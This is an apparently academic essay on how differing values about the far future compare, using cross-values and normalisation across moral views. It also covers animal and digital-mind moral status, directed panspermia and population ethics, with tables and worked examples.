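Moorhouse and MacAskill call a set of values "easygoing" if a wide range of futures are close to the best by those values, and "fussy" if only a narrow range are. Omar's values are easygoing about scale and Maria's are fussy, which is why she is the one who loses.

Omar's case also shows a gap in the definition. He is indifferent to what fills the other galaxies, so he has many equally good ideal futures, and the cross-value of his ideal to Maria is a range. It runs from almost 0, if nobody uses those galaxies, to almost 1, if happy minds fill them and she gets nearly everything she wants. She could get the top of the range by asking Omar for the galaxies. The range would extend below 0 if tormented minds might fill them, but even a slight preference against torment on Omar's part would rule that out.

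"Distance" is a loose word for what cross-values measure. If two towns are both very close to a third, they must be close to each other, but cross-values don't work that way. Suppose Bea considers a wild galaxy 99% as good as a happy one and adds up the value of the galaxies. Her ideal future contains only happy galaxies, so it is worth 1 to Maria. Tom's ideal future is worth 0.99 to Bea but still 0 to Maria.

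### Where the measure breaks down

Some people would rank an empty universe highest, usually because they think no amount of happiness can make up for suffering. Their ideal future has value 0, so calculating a cross-value would mean dividing by zero. For people who think the best future is only slightly better than nothing, the divisor is close to zero, so their cross-values can reach minus several thousand without being very informative.

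A similar problem arises in Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord's *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), which covers how to put different value functions on a common scale. Their methods would divide by zero for a theory that ranks every option equally. The paper leaves such a theory's numbers unchanged, since someone indifferent between all the options doesn't care how they are scaled. That doesn't work here, because a person who wants an empty universe cares a lot about what replaces it. A better solution is to change the unit for that person and measure how bad someone else's ideal future is as a share of how bad the worst possible future is.

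Another difficulty is that some people can't compare all outcomes. A nun might be unable to say whether a future devoted to science is better or worse than a 50% chance of one devoted to prayer. If she considered the two equally good, she should prefer the scientific future once it was slightly improved. If she still can't choose, she has no exact cross-value, though she may have a range. She might be sure that the scientific future is better than a 20% chance of the prayerful one and worse than a 70% chance, but unable to compare it with the chances in between. Moorhouse and MacAskill call completeness, the ability to compare all outcomes, "a very substantive assumption". Gambles also can't measure cross-values for people who, as they note, reject the idea of impartially better and worse outcomes altogether.

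Attitudes to risk can also distort the result. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines someone for whom each extra unit of a good, perhaps a year of healthy life, adds the same amount of value. Most people would think it reasonable for this person to prefer 30 units for certain to a 50% chance of 100, although the gamble yields 50 on average. If a cautious person is indifferent between the two, our procedure will assign 30 units half the value of 100. Cross-values taken from cautious people may therefore make middling futures look better than those people think they are.

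### Putting different people on one scale

Suppose Tom's ideal future is worth 0.3 to Maria and hers is worth 0.1 to him. Tom loses the larger share, but this doesn't show that he loses more, because each person's values are measured in a different unit. Adding up losses across people requires choosing a common unit. A single person who is unsure which of several moral views is right faces the same choice, and most of the arguments about units concern that case.

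Adding up cross-values would assume that the gap between nothing and the ideal is equally large for everyone. The best-known alternative treats the gap between the worst and best outcomes as equal, but that would be a poor basis for cross-value. If someone scores nothing at 0, the ideal at 1 and the worst possible future at −10,000, waste and complete agreement would both lie in the top hundredth of a percent of the scale.

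Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the worst-to-best scale for another reason. They imagine Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confidence in the absolutist view that lying is always wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. The scale makes a lie as bad under absolutism as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under utilitarianism. It therefore implies that she should tell the truth, even if her confidence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

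Moorhouse and MacAskill object to every scale that fixes the gap between two extreme outcomes. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On these scales, someone unsure about ethics should have responded by giving unbounded views less than a billionth of their former weight in any choice of a known size. The objection applies to adding cross-values together but not to using them one at a time, because the share of her ideal that Maria gets from Omar's civilisation really does shrink when there turn out to be more galaxies.

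Variance normalisation instead rescales each view's values so that every view has the same variance over a fixed probability distribution of options. This is meant to give every view an equal say. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer this method, partly because it is the only one they could derive from reasonable assumptions under both of their formal definitions of equal say.

In pairwise matching, we find something two views agree on and use it to set their units. The choice of match can determine which view dominates. If we match total utilitarianism, which adds up well-being, with average utilitarianism at worlds containing one person, the total view will dominate nearly every real decision about population, but if we match them at worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view will.

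Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much depends on the scale with the example of someone who gives equal credence to three utilitarian views. They call a happy, free society of a hundred billion people a "common-sense utopia."

| Outcome | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
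| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

This person must choose between two options. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

If we take the near-best future and the dystopia as the best and worst futures in the table, we can average the three views on each scale. For pairwise matching, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the worst future is equally bad on the unbounded view and the view bounded only above, so we multiply the unbounded column by 10,000. The gap between extinction and the best future is the same on the two bounded views, so we leave their columns unchanged. Extinction scores 0 in every row below, and scores are comparable only within a row.

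| What the views share | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 | Safety-focused |
| Gap from worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 | Upside-focused |
| Gap from worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 | Upside-focused |
| Pairwise matches | 167 | 1,667 | Upside-focused |

Moorhouse and MacAskill report the same winners for the extinction-to-best scale and for pairwise matching. With variance normalisation, they find the safety-focused option slightly ahead of the upside-focused one. That result depends on the probabilities used to measure the spread. Suppose we give the best future a 10% chance and common-sense utopia 50%, and split the remaining 40% between extinction and the worst future. If the worst future gets 10%, the upside-focused option wins by 0.67 to 0.47. If it gets 0.1%, the safety-focused option wins by 0.67 to 0.09.

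They cautiously conclude that, on the more plausible scales, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger for the unbounded view than for the bounded ones. If the same holds between people, Maria loses more than someone with bounded values when each gets a tenth of their ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention the reply that people with unbounded values who didn't yet know what the universe was like would want most of their influence in universes where they could create far more value than in ours, and might accept very little influence here in exchange. Until someone settles this dispute, we can use cross-values to tell which disagreements would deprive a given person of the largest share of what they want, but not which would lose humanity the most in total.

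## Which beings count: animals and digital minds

Maria wants to fill her galaxy with happy minds, but that leaves open what sort of minds. A person's *moral circle* is the set of beings whose interests that person counts for their own sake. Nearly everyone includes their family, most people include strangers abroad, and many include dogs. People agree much less about fish, insects and computer programs. (People not yet born are a separate question, which depends on whether creating a life can be good.) Leaving a being out of the circle means giving its interests zero weight, and zero weights did more damage than any others when Ruth and Sam divided their budget.

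Suppose a future city has a thousand digital workers for every human. Each human life is worth +1, and each worker's life is worth −0.01 because the workers find their work slightly unpleasant. Nadia counts only humans, so she scores one human and the accompanying workers at +1. Karl counts anything that can suffer, so he scores the same group at 1 − (1,000 × 0.01) = −9. In a city with no digital workers, their scores would match, and they could live there for decades without discovering that they disagree. If the new cities filled a galaxy, Nadia would think the outcome was extremely good, while Karl would think it was worse than an empty universe.

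The remedy might require only a small sacrifice. Suppose that giving every worker a mildly pleasant life, worth +0.01, would reduce the human's welfare by a twentieth. Karl scores the improved city at 0.95 + 10 = 10.95, and Nadia scores it at 0.95. If these two cities were the only options, Karl's favourite would have a cross-value of 0.95 to Nadia, while hers would have a cross-value of −9 ÷ 10.95 = −0.82 to him. Nadia would lose very little by accepting Karl's favourite, but she would have no reason to do so based on her own values.

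### What is a matter of fact and what is a matter of value

Nadia and Karl could disagree over whether the workers are conscious, over whether consciousness is what matters, or over how much each worker counts.

A being is conscious if it feels like something to be that being. On most accounts, whether a being is conscious is a question of fact, but there is no agreed test for it. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked academic philosophers which groups have at least some conscious members. The table gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each group.

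| Group | Philosophers who think some members are conscious |
|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95% |
| Cats | 89% |
| Newborn babies | 84% |
| Fish | 65% |
| Future AI systems | 39% |
| Flies | 35% |
| Worms | 24% |
| Plants | 7% |
| AI systems of 2020 | 3% |
| Particles | 2% |

People disagree most about whether fish, flies and future AI count morally, and these are the most numerous minds today or the most likely to become so.

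Whether a being must be conscious to count is a question of value. People who agree that a forest feels nothing can still disagree about whether it counts. Biocentrists, who value life in itself, think it does. Others think a being without experiences could still have interests if it had desires, knowledge or the ability to reflect on its own goals. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked experts on AI and consciousness about this possibility, and the median answer was a 10% chance that a computer system could have welfare without any capacity for experience. Caviola and Saad suspect the experts underrated the idea, because few mentioned the philosophical literature that supports it. What would be good for such a being depends on what makes any life go well.

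How much moral weight a being has depends on both facts and values. How intensely a pig can suffer is a question of fact. But someone could accept that a pig's pain is as intense as a child's and still think it matters a tenth as much, and no discovery about pigs would prove them wrong.

The division between factual and value disputes is less clear for anyone who doubts that consciousness is a definite property. One consideration in Caviola and Saad's survey was that there may be no fact of the matter about whether digital minds are possible. If so, a civilisation could know everything about how a program works and still have to decide whether to call it conscious. The dispute would then be partly about values. Even if there is a fact, experience can't be observed from outside, so advanced science might not settle the question. Disagreements about consciousness are therefore more likely than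 most factual disputes to last into the far future.

### How wide people's circles are

In a 2016 study, psychologist Charlie Crimston and colleagues measured people's moral circles by asking them to place 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, murderers, chimpanzees, fish, trees and coral reefs, in an inner circle of concern, an outer circle, the fringes or outside the moral boundary. People who drew wider circles also said they would be more willing to sacrifice themselves for outsiders.

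In a 2019 paper on political differences, Adam Waytz and colleagues asked Americans to divide 100 points among 16 groups, from immediate family to everything in existence. Conservatives gave more points to the nearer groups, and liberals gave more to the distant ones, including animals. But because the total was fixed, giving points to strangers or lizards left fewer for family. Someone who cares a little about lizards may therefore give them nothing, just like someone who doesn't care about them at all.

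The two people are much alike in their present choices, but not in choices about vast populations. If Nadia gave each digital worker a thousandth of the weight Karl does, the workers would count for −0.01 beside the human's +1, and she would still favour the city. But if there were ten million workers per human, they would count for −100 even to her. With enough beings, the effect of a tiny weight is closer to that of a large weight than to that of zero. Crimston's boundary between the fringes and the outside is therefore more useful here than Waytz's points, although nobody knows whether people who put an ant on the fringes would stand by the weight this implies if it were multiplied by a trillion.

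### Animals on farms

The dispute about animals already has large consequences. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization counts more than 80 billion land animals slaughtered each year, most of them chickens. Alison Mood and Phil Brooke estimated that fisheries caught between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering from animal farming may cancel out most or all of the gains in human well-being over the last few centuries. Someone who gives animals no weight would see the same centuries as an enormous success.

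The size of the loss depends on how much a chicken's welfare is worth compared with a person's. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published the best-known estimates in 2023. Its researchers estimated each animal's *welfare range*, the gap between the best and worst it can feel at a given time, with the human gap set at 1. They reviewed evidence on about 90 traits, such as whether a species trades off pain against reward, used it in several models, and adjusted for the chance that the animal isn't conscious.

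| Animal | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Middle estimate | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |

About 26 billion chickens are alive at any time. On the middle estimate, their combined capacity for welfare equals that of 8.6 billion people, slightly more than the human population, but on the low estimate it equals that of 52 million people. The estimates assume that only pleasure and pain matter, and that a unit of either counts equally whoever feels it. Someone who rejects those assumptions could accept every finding about chickens and still use much smaller weights.

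Anyone who accepts weights like these may also have to reconsider who should live in the galaxies. O'Brien's *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion* considers the total view, on which a population is better the greater its summed welfare. This view implies that a vast population of animals with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller population of happier humans. The comparison depends on how much welfare each kind of animal produces from given resources, which O'Brien calls the efficiency of welfare production. If a contented mouse had a hundredth of a human's welfare and needed a thousandth of the resources, a galaxy of mice would be ten times as good as a galaxy of people. Karl may have included animals in his circle so that humans would treat them better, but his values could then favour a future without humans.

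Animal farming may not last, though its end is not guaranteed. People buy meat for its taste and price, and hardly anyone wants the suffering for its own sake, so a civilisation that could make the same food without animals would have little reason to farm them. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, warn that indifference to animals could allow their use as resources to grow and take worse forms, and could also help spread the suffering of wild animals. The risk to wild animals would remain even if every farm closed.

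### Carrying wild nature to other worlds

Hal, who wants forests and savannahs on every suitable planet, has allies in real life. *Directed panspermia* means deliberately sending microbes to lifeless planets in the hope that they will evolve into biospheres. Lasers could push small probes with light sails to high speeds, and magnetic sails could slow them down at their destination. Because microbes weigh almost nothing and need no crew, seeding other solar systems could become practical long before people can live in them. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Anders Sandberg, who worked out the galaxy-launching scheme with Armstrong, expects such seeding to come within reach of small countries and rich individuals.

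One argument for seeding other planets with life is that life could last far longer there than on Earth. Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, notes that Earth will stay habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while some red dwarf stars will shine for trillions. If life is valuable in itself and rare in our galaxy, seeding would preserve it for a very long time. Waiting is risky even with a billion years left, because humanity might destroy itself first and no other species on Earth is likely to take over the project.

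Sivula adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Routley to support the claim that life is valuable in itself. The last person alive knows that all other life on Earth will die painlessly after her and that she could save fragments of it with some effort, but she doesn't try. Many people feel she has done something wrong, even though no human is left to be harmed. That is some evidence that people value living things apart from their usefulness, but someone could feel this way about redwoods and not about bacteria.

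The strength of the case for seeding distant planets depends on which living things count. For someone who values only humans, seeding is close to pointless. If complex or conscious creatures count, it is worthwhile unless they are already common in the galaxy. If all life counts, the value of seeding is hardest to judge in a galaxy already full of life, where some people would see no need for more and others would think more is always better. Sivula also mentions *originism*, the view that life related to ours has special importance, which would justify spreading it through a crowded galaxy.

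Environmentalists are divided too. Owe (2022), in *Greening the Universe*, makes an environmental case for carrying Earth's ecosystems into space. But the philosopher Holmes Rolston, whom Sivula quotes, says it is "Earth chauvinism" to value Earth and disvalue Jupiter, because both are products of nature with an integrity of their own. Tom would agree with Rolston. Hal's forests would ruin the galaxies Tom wants left barren almost as thoroughly as Maria's cities would. On Earth, Tom and Hal could help run the same wildlife trust, since protecting a wild place protects both its rocks and its living things.

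The main objection is that the animals that might evolve could suffer greatly. Many species produce huge numbers of young, most of which die early. A brown trout lays between 200 and 6,000 eggs in a season, and a bullfrog between 6,000 and 20,000. In a stable population, each pair leaves on average only two offspring that survive to breed, so nearly all the rest starve, fall ill or get eaten. If the young that become conscious before they die mostly have short, painful lives, a planet full of animals may contain far more suffering than happiness.

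O'Brien (2022), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argues that suffering would predictably prevail on a planet seeded with life, as it does on Earth, because natural selection favours whatever leaves most descendants, whether or not they are happy. He also argues that people who create sentient beings have duties to them, as parents do to their children, and that nobody could look after animals that appear billions of years later on a planet many light years away. This second argument doesn't depend on summing up pleasure and pain, so someone could accept it even if they thought that most wild animals have good lives.

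Brian Tomasik, who writes on reducing suffering, applies the same concern to terraforming (making a planet habitable) and to virtual worlds. He points out that people who plan such projects almost always ignore the feelings of the animals they would create. If simulated animals feel anything, simulated ecosystems could matter more than ones on terraformed planets, because a civilisation could run many of them on one planet's worth of computers.

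The objection is open to reasonable doubt. Many young animals die before they are conscious, and deaths in the first minutes of life may involve little pain. Sivula says that biologists and philosophers haven't settled whether suffering dominates in nature, and that consciousness might not evolve elsewhere. A biocentrist could grant that a seeded planet contains more suffering than happiness and still think it better than bare rock. More biological research would help with the doubts about animals, but it wouldn't change the biocentrist's view.

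For now, people on both sides can recommend the same policy. *To seed or not to seed* (Soryl and Sandberg, 2025) calls for a temporary moratorium on directed panspermia because nobody can yet predict its results and it might be impossible to undo. Sandberg says that one of them leans towards valuing life in itself and the other towards valuing only how living things feel. Sivula also thinks humanity should wait for more research. This agreement depends on not knowing how seeded planets would turn out. If someone proved that they would contain animals that mostly suffer, a person who cares only about feelings would want the moratorium made permanent, while a committed biocentrist might want it lifted.

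Wild animals might still be a small part of the far future, because minds on computers would be easier to fit into a galaxy and existing attitudes to nature mostly favour keeping it on Earth. The Outer Space Treaty requires countries to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds, so current practice is to sterilise spacecraft that land on them. But a few determined people could seed planets with life against the majority's wishes.

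In *The Case for Animal-Inclusive Longtermism* (2024), O'Brien argues that the usual reasons for caring about the distant future apply to animals at least as well as to humans, given their numbers and capacity to suffer. In *Long-term Future and Non-anthropocentric Value* (2025), Sivula accepts the core of that argument but would extend concern to environmental values in general. Both reject a future planned only for humans, but they could still disagree about Hal's savannahs.

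### Whether software can be conscious

Functionalists think a brain is conscious because of what its parts do, regardless of what they are made of, so a computer whose parts did the same things would also be conscious. On biological views, consciousness depends on living tissue, or on some chemical or physical feature of it, so even a perfect simulation of a brain would not feel pain.

The best-known argument for functionalism imagines replacing a brain gradually:

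1. Surgeons replace one of a conscious person's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did.
2. They continue until the whole brain is made of chips. Because each chip does the old neuron's job, the person behaves the same throughout and keeps describing vivid colours and a sore knee.
3. If consciousness needed living tissue, the person's experiences would have faded or vanished somewhere along the way without the person noticing or saying anything.
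4. That is very hard to believe, so consciousness doesn't need living tissue.

A defender of the biological view can question whether the chips are possible. Neurons respond to hormones, use energy and repair themselves, and a device that did all of this might have to be alive. The defender could also accept the strange result in the third step. The person's reports come from the chips, which would produce them whether or not anyone felt anything. The argument makes functionalism more plausible, but someone who already doubts that behaviour shows experience has little reason to be persuaded. The argument also concerns a copy of a brain, and most AI systems aren't built like brains.

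Experts mostly expect digital minds to be possible. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters. They asked only about systems with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will create them. The median estimates of the chance that they will exist were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

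Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The median estimate for 2040 was about 50% among both digital minds researchers and AI experts, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters, though there were only seven forecasters. A larger survey by Noemi Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found that the median AI researcher and the median member of the American public both gave a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. Caviola and Saad's 2050 figure therefore seems less likely to be a result of whom they recruited, although neither AI researchers nor the public have any special way of knowing the answer.

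Opinions about existing systems are more cautious. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note that a 2023 report by philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers found that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness. They also note that Chalmers thought it might be reasonable to give the large language models of the day a 5–10% chance of being conscious.

### Very large numbers and errors in both directions

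In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explain why digital minds could come to outweigh humans. Copying a program takes far less time than raising a child, and a population of 1,000 digital minds that doubled every year would exceed the present human population within 23 years. Each mind might also count for more than a human. A mind on fast hardware could have many more experiences in a day, and designers might be able to give it pleasures or pains far more intense than any that brains produce. Philosophers call a being that gets vastly more welfare from resources than a human does a *super-beneficiary*.

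Caviola and Saad asked respondents about both possibilities, assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median respondent expected digital minds to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one. Respondents doubted that super-beneficiaries would contribute much. The median estimate was that minds with over 1,000 times human capacity would account for 7.5% of digital welfare after ten years, and the most common answer was zero. Some respondents thought that welfare might grow more slowly than computing power, or that comparing such different minds makes no sense. These forecasts cover only one decade, a very short time compared with how long a civilisation could spend settling galaxies.

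Humans could make serious mistakes by giving digital minds too few rights. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people owning them like any other software. The minds might suffer, or be much worse off than they could have been. If death is bad in itself, switching them off or heavily altering them could amount to killing on an enormous scale. Some people would object to owning them even if the minds enjoyed their lives and wanted to do their work. In Caviola and Saad's survey, 20% of those who answered expected the overall welfare of digital minds to be negative after the first ten years, though the average answer was slightly positive.

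Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, worries about "small, weird minds" that lack political power. Cooperation has protected humans partly because they had something to offer one another, but minds that someone else made and has always controlled may have nothing to bargain with. More hopefully, designers may have no use for workers that suffer, and might build workers that feel nothing or can leave. Anthis scored the arguments on whether spreading through space would be good. The total was highly negative under about 30% of the methods he tried for combining the scores, weakly negative under 40% and weakly positive under 30%. He tells readers to be very sceptical of these numbers, which are mainly useful for showing how much the sign of the total depends on minds that few people now think about.

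Giving digital minds too much power could be just as bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that if digital minds had the vote and multiplied quickly, they would soon be the majority and control most of society. Someone who thinks human values are especially important would consider that a disaster. So would Karl if the new majority turned out not to be conscious, because the galaxies would then be full of activity that nobody experiences.

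Karl's city shows why protection and power need different amounts of evidence. Suppose he assigns probability *p* to the workers being conscious. Neglecting them has an expected value of 1 − 10*p*, and the improvement has an expected value of 0.95 + 10*p*, so the improvement is better whenever *p* is above 0.25%, or one in 400. Suppose also that the human uses as much energy as another thousand workers. Replacing the human would give 2,000 contented workers and an expected value of 20*p*, which is higher than the improved city's once *p* is above 9.5%. At *p* = 10%, Karl would choose to replace the human, despite a 90% chance that nobody in the resulting city feels anything. Many people who would accept the improvement at one in 400 would refuse this gamble, either because they dislike risking everything or because they think humans matter in a way that the calculation leaves out.

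*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the AIMS survey, which questioned nationally representative samples of Americans in 2021 and 2023, 3,500 people in all. One in five thought that some AI system was already sentient, meaning able to feel. If AI became sentient, 38% would support legal rights for it, but 69% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. The same person can consistently support both, since a ban would avoid the question of what such minds are owed. In 2024 the Sentience Institute, which runs AIMS, also found that users of the online platform Prolific showed less moral concern for AI than a representative sample, even after it adjusted for demographic differences.

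### Whether the future must stay human

If Karl replaced the humans in his city with twice as many contented workers, and was right that the workers are conscious, his score would be 20 and Nadia's would be zero. Karl could reply that he has nothing against humans and would have kept them if they had used less power.

Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, ask whether humanity should replace itself with something superior in every morally relevant respect, if all humans would die as a result. Someone who would accept any worthy successor can say yes. Belonging to a particular species doesn't seem to make a being more important, and evolution shaped humans to reproduce, so it would be surprising if the human body were the best possible arrangement of matter by any moral standard. Baum and Owe report that the philosopher Derek Shiller has defended such a replacement, even if it meant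 human extinction.

People who say no may object to the killing, or may think it is too much to ask people to give up everyone they love. Neither objection applies if humans have fewer children over many generations while their successors multiply. Someone who still objects to this gradual change wants humanity to continue for its own sake, much as a person might want their language to survive even though their grandchildren could be just as happy speaking another. Others distrust the word "superior" and expect that any real successors would lack something humans value.

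People who agree that the future needn't be human can still disagree about most of what should be in it, because they have different standards for a worthy successor. Karl would accept contented workers. Someone else might insist on curiosity or love, or on successors who remember humanity, and would be about as disappointed in Karl's workers as Nadia is.

Baum and Owe propose preserving Earth and its surroundings for humans and other Earth life, and optimising the rest of the reachable cosmos for some other conception of value. They suggest that even preserving the whole Milky Way would take almost nothing from a successor civilisation. Shulman and Bostrom similarly calculate that if super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%, the outcome would be 99.99% as good as possible by total utilitarian standards, and humans could still be extremely rich.

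How well this works depends on what the human side wants. A person who wants humanity to survive and flourish would get nearly everything. If Nadia wants as many human lives as possible, she would get almost nothing, as Maria would from Omar's single galaxy. Baum and Owe reject the view that the whole cosmos should be left roughly as it is. They can't definitively rule out the view that even Earth should be optimised, although they find the arguments against favouring one's own species "absolutely compelling".

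It may be hard to say whether a future is human. Suppose that everyone copies their mind onto a computer and the original bodies die. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 54% of philosophers thought or leaned towards thinking that a person whose brain was replaced by a digital copy would be dead, and 28% that the person would survive. People could disagree about whether a galaxy of such copies, with human memories and family lives, was humanity's greatest success or its extinction, and someone who thinks that software can't feel could believe that the galaxy contained no one.

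## Whether it is good to create more people

People who agree about which beings count can still disagree about how many of them there should be. Karl would replace a human with a thousand contented workers because he adds up welfare, but not everyone values a population by its total welfare. *Population ethics* studies how to compare populations of different sizes, and Derek Parfit gave the field its present form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Most people don't need a position on it, since couples rarely ask whether having another child would make the world better, but a civilisation that manufactured minds would have to decide how many to make.

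The main views combine the number of lives with how good those lives are. In these formulas, *N* is the number of people who ever live and *A* is their average lifetime welfare. A life with welfare 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| View | Value of a population |
|---|---|
| Total | *N* × *A* |
| Critical-level | *N* × (*A* − *c*), where *c* is a fixed level of welfare, usually positive |
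| Average | *A* |
| Variable-value | *A* × *g*(*N*), where *g* rises with *N* but levels off |

The total view starts from the idea that a happy life is good for whoever has it, and the billionth such life is as good as the first. It also lets people ignore lives their choices don't affect. Parfit thought that research on ancient Egypt couldn't be relevant to whether a couple should have a child. On the average view it could be, because whether the child would raise or lower the average could depend on how happy the Egyptians were.

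The critical-level view shares this advantage, but it holds that a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above *c*. It appeals to people who doubt that we have reason to create someone whose life would be barely tolerable. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the average view. If you had to choose a society without knowing which of its members you would be, you would do best to choose the one with the highest average welfare. Critics reply that this assumes you will exist, when part of the question is whether to create you. Variable-value views are close to the total view for small populations and to the average view for large ones.

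### Why every view has a hard case

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) describes a hard case for the average view, in which someone adds a slightly less unhappy person to a world of ten extremely unhappy people. If the ten each have welfare −100 and the newcomer has −90, the average rises to about −99, so the average view implies that creating another miserable person improved the world.

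The total view leads to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living would be better. Ten billion people with welfare 100 have a total welfare of one trillion, so 1.1 trillion people with welfare 1 would be better.

A positive critical level avoids this by counting lives barely worth living as a loss, but that causes a different problem. With *c* = 3, a million people in agony with welfare −50 have a total value of −53 million. Thirty million people with welfare 1 have a total value of −60 million, so a world of mildly good lives counts as worse than a world of agony under this view. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this kind of result the Strong Sadistic Conclusion.

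Parfit also showed that the Repugnant Conclusion threatens people who never add up welfare:

1. Start with 10 billion people who have welfare 100.
2. Add another 10 billion people with welfare 40, without affecting anyone else. Their lives are well worth living, so it is hard to see how this makes the world worse.
3. Now give all 20 billion people welfare 75. The worse-off half gains more than the better-off half loses, and the total, the average and equality all improve.
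4. It seems to follow that 20 billion people with welfare 75 are better than 10 billion with welfare 100. Repeating the steps leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living.

Someone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the steps or deny that "better than" is transitive. Under average and critical-level views, the second step can fail.

In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), Arrhenius proved that the difficulty is general. Any theory that ranks populations by welfare alone and satisfies three modest conditions implies at least one of three unwelcome results: the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that adding tormented lives can be better than adding lives worth living, or the claim that an unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size with higher average welfare. One of the conditions is that if two populations are the same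 size and everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better. His later theorems use weaker conditions. A theory can avoid some of the unwelcome results by treating certain populations as incomparable or by ranking some levels of welfare infinitely above others, but many philosophers find those moves just as hard to accept.

Twenty-nine researchers responded with a joint statement, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). They agreed that a theory isn't inadequate merely because it implies the conclusion. Their reasons included the impossibility results and the unreliability of intuitions about enormous numbers. The signatories included defenders of different theories, and they didn't claim that the conclusion is true.

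The theorems suggest that reflection might not end the disagreement. If every theory has an implication that almost everyone dislikes, two careful people could know all the arguments and still disagree about which implication to accept.

### Dividing the same resources into lives

The Repugnant Conclusion compares populations regardless of the resources they need. A civilisation with fixed resources must choose between many lives that use few resources each and fewer lives that use more. Suppose it has *R* units of resources, and a life that uses *r* units has welfare ln(*r*). One unit then provides a neutral life, and each further unit adds less welfare than the last. The civilisation can support *R*/*r* lives at *r* units each.

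Maria accepts the total view, so she maximises *R* × ln(*r*)/*r*. Its slope is *R* × (1 − ln(*r*))/*r*², which is zero when ln(*r*) = 1, so she gives each person *e* units, about 2.7. Each person then has welfare 1. Ines has a critical level of 3, so she maximises *R* × (ln(*r*) − 3)/*r*. The same calculation gives ln(*r*) = 4, so she gives each person *e*⁴ units, about 55, and each has welfare 4. Victor accepts the average view, so he gives everything to one person.

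With a million units, their plans compare as follows. Each percentage is a share of that person's best possible score.

| | Maria's plan | Ines's plan | Victor's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | 367,879 | 18,316 | 1 |
| Welfare of each life | 1 | 4 | 13.8 |
| Maria's score (total view) | 100% | 20% | 0.004% |
| Ines's score (critical level 3) | −4,017% | 100% | 0.06% |
| Victor's score (average view) | 7% | 29% | 100% |

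Maria and Ines both want good lives for many people, but Ines would consider Maria's plan about 40 times as bad as her own is good. Maria would create twenty times as many people as Ines, each 2 units below Ines's critical level. Under Ines's plan, Maria would lose 80% of the value she could have had, but she would still much prefer that plan to nothing.

In this model, the result depends only on the gap *d* between two people's critical levels. Maria's is 0. The person with the lower level gets (1 + *d*)*e*^(−*d*) of their best possible value from the other's plan, and the person with the higher level gets (1 − *d*)*e*^*d*.

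| Gap between critical levels | Cross-value to the person with the lower level | Cross-value to the person with the higher level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.41 | −7.4 |
| 3 | 0.20 | −40 |

A small gap does almost no harm. At a gap of 1, one person creates lives exactly at the other's critical level, so the other sees the whole plan as a waste. At larger gaps, every additional life makes things worse by the other's standard.

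The people in Maria's ideal population may have lives well worth living. Each life uses up a unit of resources before it becomes worth living at all, so spreading resources too thinly would waste them. If welfare were ln(1 + *r*), even a tiny amount of resources would make a life slightly good, so she would keep dividing them among more people, and each person's welfare would approach zero. Whether the total view recommends something like the Repugnant Conclusion in practice therefore depends partly on how many resources it takes to run a mind.

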